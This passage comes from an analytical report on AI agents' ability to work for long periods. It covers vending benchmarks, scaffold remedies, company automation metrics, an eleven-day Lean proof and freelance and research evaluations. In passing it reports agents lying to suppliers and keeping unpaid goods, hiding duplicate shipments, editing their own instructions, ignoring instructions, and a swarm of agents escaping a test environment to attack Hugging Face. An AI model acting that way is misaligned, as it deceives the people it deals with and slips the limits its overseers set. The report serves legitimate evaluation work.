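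An agent that stays active for a year can also misremember what happened. Andon Labs says that models "misremember prices all the time". It therefore counts a false price quoted to a supplier as a lie only if the true price was in the agent's context window or the agent's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Some agents did lie, and some profit came from other kinds of dishonesty. For example, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, which raised its score.

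Agents have done much worse with real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen online businesses that agents thought up and ran. The businesses made twelve sales in total, and each lost between $18 and $503. Many new businesses sell almost nothing at first, and these agents had to find a good idea as well as carry it out. The results are a reason not to treat simulated profits as a forecast of real ones, but they provide little evidence about how long an agent can stay on task.

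### Remedies and the evidence for them

Developers can address most of these failures by changing the scaffold, though some require changes to the model itself.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan and progress file | Forgotten instructions, drift | The agent has to read it, and it may contain mistakes |
| Compaction | Full context window | The summary may drop or distort details |
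| Separate agents to build and review | False completion, mistaken notes | Both may make the same mistake |
| Tests after every step | Mistakes that later work builds on | Tests miss whatever they don't cover |
| Saved states | Piling one failed repair on another | They can't reverse a payment or recall an email |
| Training on long tasks | Self-reinforcing errors, poor recovery | The model may learn to pass tests without doing the job |

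On the payment system, the agent would first write a plan with the developer's condition at the top, and the scaffold would show it the plan again after every compaction. The agent would run the tests after each change and save every version that passed. If several repairs in a row failed, the scaffold would restore the last good version. Before the agent could report that it was done, a second agent would compare the result with the original request.

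These steps are sensible, but few experiments have measured what each one adds. Sinha and colleagues tested a simple form of context management by showing a model only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept the total correct, because it saw fewer of its old mistakes. The model could do without earlier turns because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. But the payment agent needs the condition from the first day, so its scaffold would have to keep instructions and decisions while removing failed attempts.

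The experiment with invented answers supports the same conclusion, since models were more accurate when the record in their context contained no errors. When a scaffold restores a saved version of the payment system, it should therefore probably also shorten the record of failed repairs to one line on what didn't work. If it restores only the files, the twenty failed attempts remain in the model's context.

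Telling a model to check itself helped much less. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed faster. Qwen3 models that were already reasoning barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn also gave only a small gain, far less than using the same amount of text for step-by-step reasoning.

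A test in the shop's software avoids this problem because a program calculates the correct price, regardless of what the model wrote earlier. Running such tests is a better safeguard than asking the agent whether it is sure. Self-checking is still useful where no test exists, but it isn't independent verification.

The evidence for separate reviewers is weaker. In the original vending test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked its helper what the helper had done, while other models generally gave instructions and moved on. Claude also made the most money, but it differed from the other models in many ways, so these checks may not explain its profit. Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending business inside Anthropic, did better in its second phase, which added agents in new roles. As IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes, Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, revised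 instructions and extra tools at the same time, so the results don't show how much the new roles contributed.

Notes have a similar gap, because an agent can save information and still fail to use it. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, prompts the agent to save important information before compressing the record, and keeps daily logs and a searchable long-term memory. These features address the loss of information, but Luna already had the attendance policy in its memory. A reminder to compare each week's late arrivals with the policy would have addressed that failure more directly than more storage.

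None of the remedies in the table makes an agent ask for help at the right time. The most reliable approach may be to take part of that decision away from the model. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly check that assesses an agent's output before release and sends uncertain cases to a person. For the shop, the scaffold could prevent the agent from switching off the old payment system until the accountant has confirmed that the books are closed. Such rules work well for dangers someone has foreseen, but for unforeseen ones the agent still has to recognise that something is wrong.

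Better training and reasoning have the strongest evidence for keeping an agent going. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even four numbers from the word list in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, managed more than a hundred. GPT-5 reached 2,176 at 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models aim for a correct result instead of continuing the existing pattern. But the scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the training helped models resist old mistakes. They call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

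### Whether agents need to learn on the job

Opinions differ on whether such remedies can ever be enough for weeks of independent work. Sceptics argue that the agent never becomes more skilled at the job, because the model's parameters don't change during a run. It can write down that the payment provider rejects certain cards, but after a month it still reads that note as a newcomer would. People also learn a lot that they never write down, such as which parts of a program tend to break. Sceptics therefore think agents need a way to update the model itself from experience.

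The opposing view is that notes and a long context window already provide enough learning. A model that reads good notes at the start of each session can behave as though it remembered earlier sessions, and training can make it better at writing and using notes. In its best run on the original vending test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its daily sales and learned that it sold more at weekends, without any change to its parameters. The human player didn't discover this pattern.

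METR found that agents perform like contractors who are new to a program rather than like its maintainers, who are much faster, and this supports the sceptics. But those agents had no notes from months of earlier work on the same software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap good notes could close. Sinha and colleagues add that people usually get better at a task with practice, whereas the models without reasoning got worse. Earlier mistakes no longer hurt the performance of the models with reasoning, but that doesn't mean those models improved with practice.

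The results over a simulated year support the other side, because the best agents stayed active and made a profit with fixed parameters and a set of notes. However, running one vending machine is a simple job, and the important facts about it would probably fit on a few pages. Replacing a payment system involves thousands of details, and the agent can't know in advance which of them will matter.

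The evidence therefore suggests that learning on the job isn't necessary for every long task, but it doesn't show whether notes can replace experience in complicated ones. *AutoVend* mentions new tests of whether agents turn experience into reusable abilities. A useful version for the shop would have an agent make twenty repairs to the same program, once with its notes from earlier repairs and once without. If the agent with notes improved as quickly as a new employee, the case for updating the model would be much weaker.

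Either kind of learning can also preserve bad habits. In the vending test, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own operating instructions. The shop's developer can open the notes and delete a bad rule, but she would have a much harder time finding the same rule if the agent had learned it through a change to its parameters.

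## How much human help agents get in real work

If the developer corrects the agent twice during the payment project and the new system then works, the shop has what it wanted, but the agent didn't build it alone. Tests such as METR's don't measure this kind of help, because no one helps the agent during them. The most detailed figures on help at work come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have measured how their staff use the companies' own agents. Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in the results.

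### OpenAI's research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published that November, reported that the unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

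The figures in the two reports are easy to confuse because the September figure is a share of successful tasks, while the November figures are shares of all the tasks counted. Suppose researchers give agents 100 long tasks, and the agents finish 13 alone, finish 20 with help and fail at 67. The unaided success rate is 13%, and 61% of the successes involved help. If the agents later finish 35 of the 100 tasks alone, the share of successes that involved help could be anything from zero to 65%, depending on how many of the other 65 tasks they finish with help. An employer would want to know that number, because an agent that needs one hint on those tasks is far more useful than one that never finishes them.

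Journalists have also misreported what OpenAI's hours measure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) says the agents spent four to eight hours on the four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI was estimating how long a person would take. The article also says that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its researchers work, but OpenAI's figure of 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" counts eight-hour days of running time, not output.

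### How OpenAI decides that an agent succeeded

OpenAI has far too many sessions for people to grade, so in the September report it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts other agents' sessions by outcome. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. It counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome" and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Its graph of success rates also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

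Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could bias the rates in either direction. At the shop, a repair has a clear outcome if the tests pass and the new version goes live, but a plan for next year's discounts may never have one. If agents are worse at such plans than at repairs, leaving the plans out makes the agents look better than they are. But a developer who gets a good answer may just close the window, and if a classifier leaves that task out because it finds no sign of success, the agents look worse than they are.

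A classifier can also misclassify work that only looks finished as complete. OpenAI's researchers say such work is common enough to require close supervision. The rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates. The direction of change is more reliable than the exact figures, provided the classifier and the mix of tasks stayed about the same.

### An 80% horizon of about 15 minutes

Naam, who compared METR's horizons with companies' figures on their own work, read an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes from an OpenAI chart. That sounds implausible for agents that finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks alone, but the two figures are compatible. METR's formula can be fitted through OpenAI's two rates for each month, treating each range as a single task length in its middle (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes):

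| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the length of task that agents finish alone half the time grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length they finish alone four times out of five hardly changed. The 80% column is much less reliable than the 50% column, because it extends a curve based on two points to tasks about a tenth as long as those OpenAI measured. A change of one or two percentage points in either rate would move it noticeably. Still, it suggests that Naam's figure isn't a misreading.

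Agents with a short horizon of this kind may still be useful for longer work, since the human help that rescues a task may take only a minute. But on these numbers, a company that wanted an agent to work alone and be right 80% of the time would have to give it very small jobs.

### Uneven results across kinds of work

The averages combine work that agents usually finish with work at which they usually fail. The table adds rates from TechRadar and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), to those in OpenAI's own summary:

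| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Software for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories that may include some of the narrower tasks. The rates also don't account for task length, so agents may do better at monitoring partly because monitoring tasks are shorter.

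With differences this large, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of its work and inference the rest, its overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to half, the rate rises to 52%. OpenAI warns that a change in what researchers delegate may explain part of its improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This is a specific concern because technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, were among the uses that had grown most since January, according to OpenAI's September report.

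But the same report describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would have lowered the rates. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect. A doubling in seven months is probably too large to come only from a change in the mix of tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it did without the rates for each kind of work in both months.

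Some evidence about technical questions doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers presumably wouldn't ask their colleagues less often if the agents' answers were usually wrong.

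### Help that an intervention rate leaves out

An intervention rate covers only the work done after someone gives the agent a task. At OpenAI, people still decide almost everything before that point, and high-level planning is a minimal part of what the agents produce. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the central ideas they named. Those who did the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

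This kind of help is hard to count, but it may matter more than corrections. The shop's developer decided to replace the old payment system, chose the new one and noticed that the accountant needed the old one until the end of the month. If the agent then did everything else without further input from her, its intervention rate would be zero.

A falling rate may also mean that people are paying less attention. In October, the typical researcher at OpenAI ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, about 46 hours of running time, or nearly two agents working day and night. At busy times, two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen. Someone running sixteen agents can't follow what each one is doing, so she will miss some mistakes she would have corrected if she were watching only one, and the record will contain fewer interventions.

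People sometimes fail to step in when they should. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used, then restored it with tighter restrictions. This was one of the most important human interventions of the year, but it would barely change an intervention rate calculated per task.

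### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research work by how much of it Claude does. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task (level AL4) if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share of work Claude led at under 1% in February, and Infobae reported 26% for August 2026. None of the work Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

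"Leads" overstates Claude's role here. The person who leads a laboratory project usually decides what the project is, but in this case a person sets the goal and watches while Claude does most of the work. The definition also allows the supervisor to step in, so a task that needed three corrections could still count as one that Claude led.

The sharp rise since February may partly reflect the use of a threshold, which can exaggerate gradual progress. If Claude could do slightly less than half of many tasks in February and slightly more than half of them in August, those tasks would all move into the "leads" category. Anthropic also notes that its own models made the ratings. If the models overrate Claude's work to the same degree each month, the 26% is too high but the trend is still real. If newer models give the same work higher ratings than older ones did, the trend is in doubt too. Having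 people outside Anthropic rate a sample would resolve much of this uncertainty.

The 26% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic counts all of its AI research and development. For example, a laboratory with 100 equally large tasks might give 50 to agents. If the agents finish 23 of these alone and do most of the work on three more under supervision, they score 46% on OpenAI's measure and about 26% on Anthropic's.

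Infobae also relays a report by The Defiant that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's work from inside. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate is valuable because it comes from outside the company, but it measures how much faster the work goes, and an agent that needs constant correction can still make a team faster.

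### Checking as the remaining human work

Anthropic also says that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. This figure measures who wrote the code, so code counts as Claude's even if a programmer specified each change in detail and rejected the first two versions.

Reviewing that code now limits how fast Anthropic can work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a change to the shop's software takes six hours to write and two to review. If an agent writes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 2.6 hours instead of eight. That is about three times as fast, but review now takes up more than three-quarters of the time. An agent that wrote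 the change instantly would save only another 36 minutes.

Outside AI companies, people seem to let agents run more freely as they gain experience, but they keep supervising. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use in practice found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

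Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that Claude needed less help, because success would probably have fallen if people had merely stopped paying attention.

Anthropic found in data up to November 2025 that people in ordinary conversations with Claude were again more likely to work through a task with the model than to hand the whole task over. The data predate Claude Opus 4.5 and were collected before agents spread much beyond programming, so the balance may have changed since.

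The companies' figures differ in what they count as well as in who does the counting:

| Measure | Share of what? | Who judges | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unaided success | Tasks given to agents | OpenAI's estimates | 46% for two to four hours, October 2026 |
| OpenAI, interventions | Successful tasks | An automatic classifier | Over half for four to eight hours, September 2026 |
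| Anthropic, "leads" | All AI research and development | Anthropic's own models | 26%, August 2026 |
| Anthropic, code written | Code added to its systems | Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 |

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

These averages include few, if any, runs that last for days. The best-documented run of that length produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages written for other mathematicians. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean, including even the obvious steps. Mathematicians expected this to take years. Anthropic says that Claude did it in 11 days in August 2026, "working largely autonomously".

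Claude relied on a great deal of earlier work by people. It followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. It also built on Mathlib, the main library of proofs in Lean, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects, mostly from one at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem.

The decisive preparation was a software platform called Prove2Me, which the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. In the first attempts, dozens of agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, it arranges mathematical statements in a tree and tracks which depend on which. An agent could look up which statements were still unproved, choose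 one, prove it and submit the proof, without having to remember what the others had done. It could also search plain-language descriptions to see whether a result it needed already existed.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run day by day. The agents started in the early hours of 7 August, proved about 2,100 theorems on the second day, had passed 10,000 by the sixth and finished on 17 August. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. For example, Peng told the agents to "push" a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur. This is light supervision, although a suggestion about priorities from the platform's designer may help more than many corrections from someone else.

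The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks. That afternoon they revised the estimate to days to a week, and they finished the same evening. A manager could not have relied on the plan to decide when to come back.

### Why errors didn't accumulate

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. Lean checks the proof of each one, so an agent whose proof fails finds out at once and can try again, and no later theorem depends on a faulty proof. Without these checks, even if an agent had a 99.9% chance of proving each theorem correctly, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be less than one in a trillion.

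The platform therefore turned one enormous task into tens of thousands of short ones, each with a reliable test. Unlike the thousand unrelated problems in METR's example, the theorems depend on each other, but the software tracked the dependencies so that no single agent had to. The 11 days are also the running time of a team. If thirty agents work around the clock for 11 days, they use 330 days of running time in total, but neither number is a time horizon.

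Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. If an agent posts a false lemma, others may waste hours trying to prove it. Agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second agent confirmed it and dropped its planned approach. These reviews saved time, but the correctness of the result doesn't depend on them.

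Trust in the proof depends on Lean and on the one line that states the theorem. A separate program confirmed that this line matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof also passed an independent checker. The files are public, so sceptics can run the check themselves, which they can't do for any of the companies' percentages.

Even a proof checker can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a contradiction in Lean that "proved" the same theorem in a few lines. Lean can evaluate an expression by its ordinary method or by a faster one that runs compiled code. For one piece of text, the ordinary method gave an empty result and the fast one gave the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the first part of the problem within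 hours and the rest in five days. A proof that relies on the fast method normally has to assume an extra axiom. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so the fault is unlikely to affect it. An agent under pressure to finish might still find such a gap before people do, so independent checkers are worth using.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial College project and has a five-year grant for the same formalisation, called the result extraordinary. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*. Both judgements seem right, because the theorem was already known to be true and the achievement was completing a very long job in which a machine could check every step.

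The approach also worked on a smaller scale. Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, an important result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, using Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions.

### Two days of coding at an advertising agency

Evidence from ordinary businesses is much thinner. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* relies on Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the marketing agency Monks. He said that agents there had worked for 36 to 48 hours while "not making mistakes", and that large projects can take several days.

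Most of this work is coding on the agency's own software. Staff write the requirements before a run starts, and the agents are then meant to work without supervision. Ter Haar said that how well staff frame the job affects the results. On longer projects, several agents divide the work, test their code against the requirements and review each other's code. Until a few months earlier, developers had to write detailed instructions for dividing the tasks among agents, but newer models do this themselves.

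The claim that the agents made no mistakes deserves little weight, because the agents tested their own work, ter Haar has reasons to present his company as advanced, and there are no published error counts. The length of the runs is more believable, but it measures how long the agents ran, not how long a person would need to do the same work.

Ter Haar's comments about other work at Monks are more informative because they are less favorable to the agents. The agents can produce 50 marketing ideas in ten minutes, and most are acceptable if the brief is conventional. When staff ask for something bolder, perhaps five of the 50 are any good, and finding them can take so long that it isn't worth the effort. Monks relies heavily on experienced people to choose among the ideas, even though it can leave agents to work on code alone for two days.

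### Six days on an open question

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two runs that had no automatic check on the quality of the result. A team based mainly at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team gave these questions to agents, along with thousands of dollars for computing and six days to produce a paper. The agents also had AI tools for reviewing their drafts.

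The original authors rejected both papers. Each run ended with hours to spare and more than half the budget for model use unspent. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore and how often to request reviews.

The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results and continuing in the same direction. A researcher who told the agents on the second day to return to their original idea might have helped a great deal. The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so this is a case study of how such runs fail and can't establish how often they do.

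### Do agents need work that a machine can check?

The successful long runs described here are in software and formal mathematics, where a program can test the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar example from research, the CORE-Bench test, in which an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. The right answers on CORE-Bench are known in advance, whereas the Princeton team's agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea was promising.

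Automatic checking doesn't guarantee success, however. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents couldn't coordinate, even though Lean could check every line. OpenAI's figures fit the theory even less well. Software for running models can be tested for correct output and adequate speed, yet it has the lowest rate in OpenAI's breakdown, at 25%. Communication, which is much harder for a machine to judge, has a rate of 69%.

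Some of this is probably due to difficulty. Writing a clear message to colleagues may be easy, while writing fast software that runs on many machines at once is hard with or without tests. OpenAI's classifier may also apply a looser standard to messages than to code. But the figures do show that whether a machine can check the work is a poor predictor of whether an agent will finish a task without help. Machine checking seems to matter most in very long runs, where small errors would otherwise add up.

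A check is also more useful when the agent can't ignore it. Lean rejected bad proofs, so the agents couldn't proceed as if they were good. The AI reviewers of the two papers only gave advice, which the agents could acknowledge and then ignore. At the shop, an automatic test that blocks the release of a faulty payment system is more useful than a second agent that writes a perceptive comment about it.

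Successes may also cluster in checkable work because success is harder to confirm elsewhere. Anthropic could announce its proof with confidence because Lean had verified it. If an agent spent 11 days writing an excellent marketing strategy, the company might not know for a year that it was excellent. OpenAI's method also favors checkable work, since it leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Agents may therefore be somewhat better at work that is hard to check than the published cases suggest, though the two rejected papers are a reason not to assume so.

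Monks plans to extend the method soon by having agents respond to trends, answer comments and revise posts that perform badly, with engagement data as the check. This data arrives quickly and in large amounts, so it may well let agents run longer without help. But it is a much weaker test than Lean, because an offensive post can get as many comments as a good one. Someone at the client will have to tell them apart.

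## From test tasks to whole jobs

Somebody at the client has to notice that a popular post is offensive, but a list of that person's tasks would probably leave this out. A test task starts after someone has decided what the work is, and it ends when someone scores the result. An employee is also responsible for much of what surrounds the task. In the online shop, the developer's job includes:

- finding out what is wanted, as when the marketing department asks for "a better discount page" and she learns that customers simply can't see where to enter the code;
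- setting priorities, such as leaving a crooked logo alone while the checkout is losing orders;
- coordinating, for example by agreeing with the accountant on a date for switching payment systems;
- learning the workplace, including which supplier's price files usually contain mistakes;
- judging quality, as when she holds back a repair that passes every test but would confuse customers;
- staying within her authority, which lets her change how prices appear but not what they are.

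An agent could be bad at several of these six things and still do most of the developer's tasks. Even passing every task in a test wouldn't show whether it can do any of the six, because the test's writers had already done them. Studies of complete work vary in how many of the six they leave to the agent.

### Freelance projects with a written brief

The largest study of this kind uses projects that professionals had already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They include animated advertisements, architectural plans, 3D models, games, music and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633).

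The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent succeeds if most of them consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, which is high for judgements that include whether a drawing looks professional.

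In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects accounted for 1.2% of the total price, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete work in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. An employee would have noticed many of these problems by opening the file.

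Scores have risen quickly since then, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports:

| Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. The Decoder reported 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that had scores at the time. The difference is trivial, since a different sample of 240 projects could easily have changed the result by four or five percentage points. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so today's best rate is probably higher.

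Some of the increase comes from improvements to the agents' set-up. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project. The newest models had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and more than thirty professional programs. A second agent also inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety says this review improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it gives no figures for the effect. A client who wants a finished floor plan has no reason to care whether the model or the set-up improved, but the difference matters when using these scores to predict the next model's abilities.

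The projects test whether an agent can judge quality, but they leave out much else in a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team, work that requires contact with the client, open-ended roles, and work whose quality only becomes clear later. They also told the agents not to ask questions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such self-contained projects wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole professions.

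The choice of projects also lowers the agents' score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. The 15.8% therefore applies only to the projects they chose, and agents could complete a higher or lower share of all remote work.

The length of a project was also a poor guide to whether an agent could finish it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time people needed for a project increased, so it decided against calculating a time horizon. A model can take minutes to produce digital art that would take a person hours, yet be unable to transcribe a short piece of music.

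### Research without a set answer

A research question leaves more to the agent than a client's brief does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the two six-day runs whose papers the original researchers rejected. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question behind an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's version. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

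One question was how to understand and control the "personas" that a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model is suited to. The graders gave the agents' papers a 2 ("Reject") and a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

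The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and collected reviews by email. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. People intervened three times but suggested no research ideas. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable papers.

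The agents did badly at setting priorities. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The set-up may have encouraged this claim, since the agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

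The agents' judgement of quality was more mixed. They dropped attractive claims when the experiments didn't support them, and the main agents caught all five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. But they were much better at checking whether a finding was true than at deciding whether it was worth having. The shop's developer needs both skills, because even a correct repair wastes a day if no customer visits the page.

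AI reviewers identified the papers as weak. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviews might help train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the runs can't show whether the tool would have recommended accepting a good one.

They repeated one of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used a real dataset, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data, but otherwise it had most of the same problems. It also spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, so it could do nothing for the remaining time, almost a hundred hours. The shared problems make it less likely that an unsuitable scaffold explains the failures.

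The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself uncontrollably. That could have influenced which questions the team chose and how it interpreted the logs. It is unlikely to explain the rejections, since the graders' objections were specific and the AI reviewers raised many of them too. The age of the models is a greater limitation. The team didn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

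### Running a shop

An agent that runs a business has to deal with customers and with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was just a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, but the agent had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

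In the first phase, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees, who especially liked tungsten cubes, talked it into selling them products at a substantial loss. Setting a profitable price takes only simple arithmetic, but the agent failed because it gave in when customers wanted a lower price, which a test of its arithmetic would have missed.

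By December 2025 the shop was making a profit, which The Decoder attributes to better software and more bureaucracy. The agent still made legal errors and odd decisions, and people could still manipulate it. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the people who designed the procedures, though human shop assistants also do better with rules about who can approve a discount. An owner who heard only that "an AI runs a profitable shop" might leave out the rules and lose money, as the shop did in its first phase.

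Claudius had unusually mischievous customers, and one office shop is too small a sample for a failure rate. Problems of this kind did continue into 2026 at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm and its shop in San Francisco. Project Vend covers more of an employee's responsibilities than the freelance projects or the research papers do:

| Part of a job | Freelance projects | Research papers | Project Vend |
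|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | No, the client's brief supplies it | Partly, since people set the question | Yes |
| Setting priorities | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinating | No | Only with helper agents | Yes |
| Learning the workplace | No | No | Partly |
| Judging quality | Yes | Yes | Partly, through sales |
| Staying within authority | No | Partly, through limits on time and length | Yes |

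### How the scoring changes the answer

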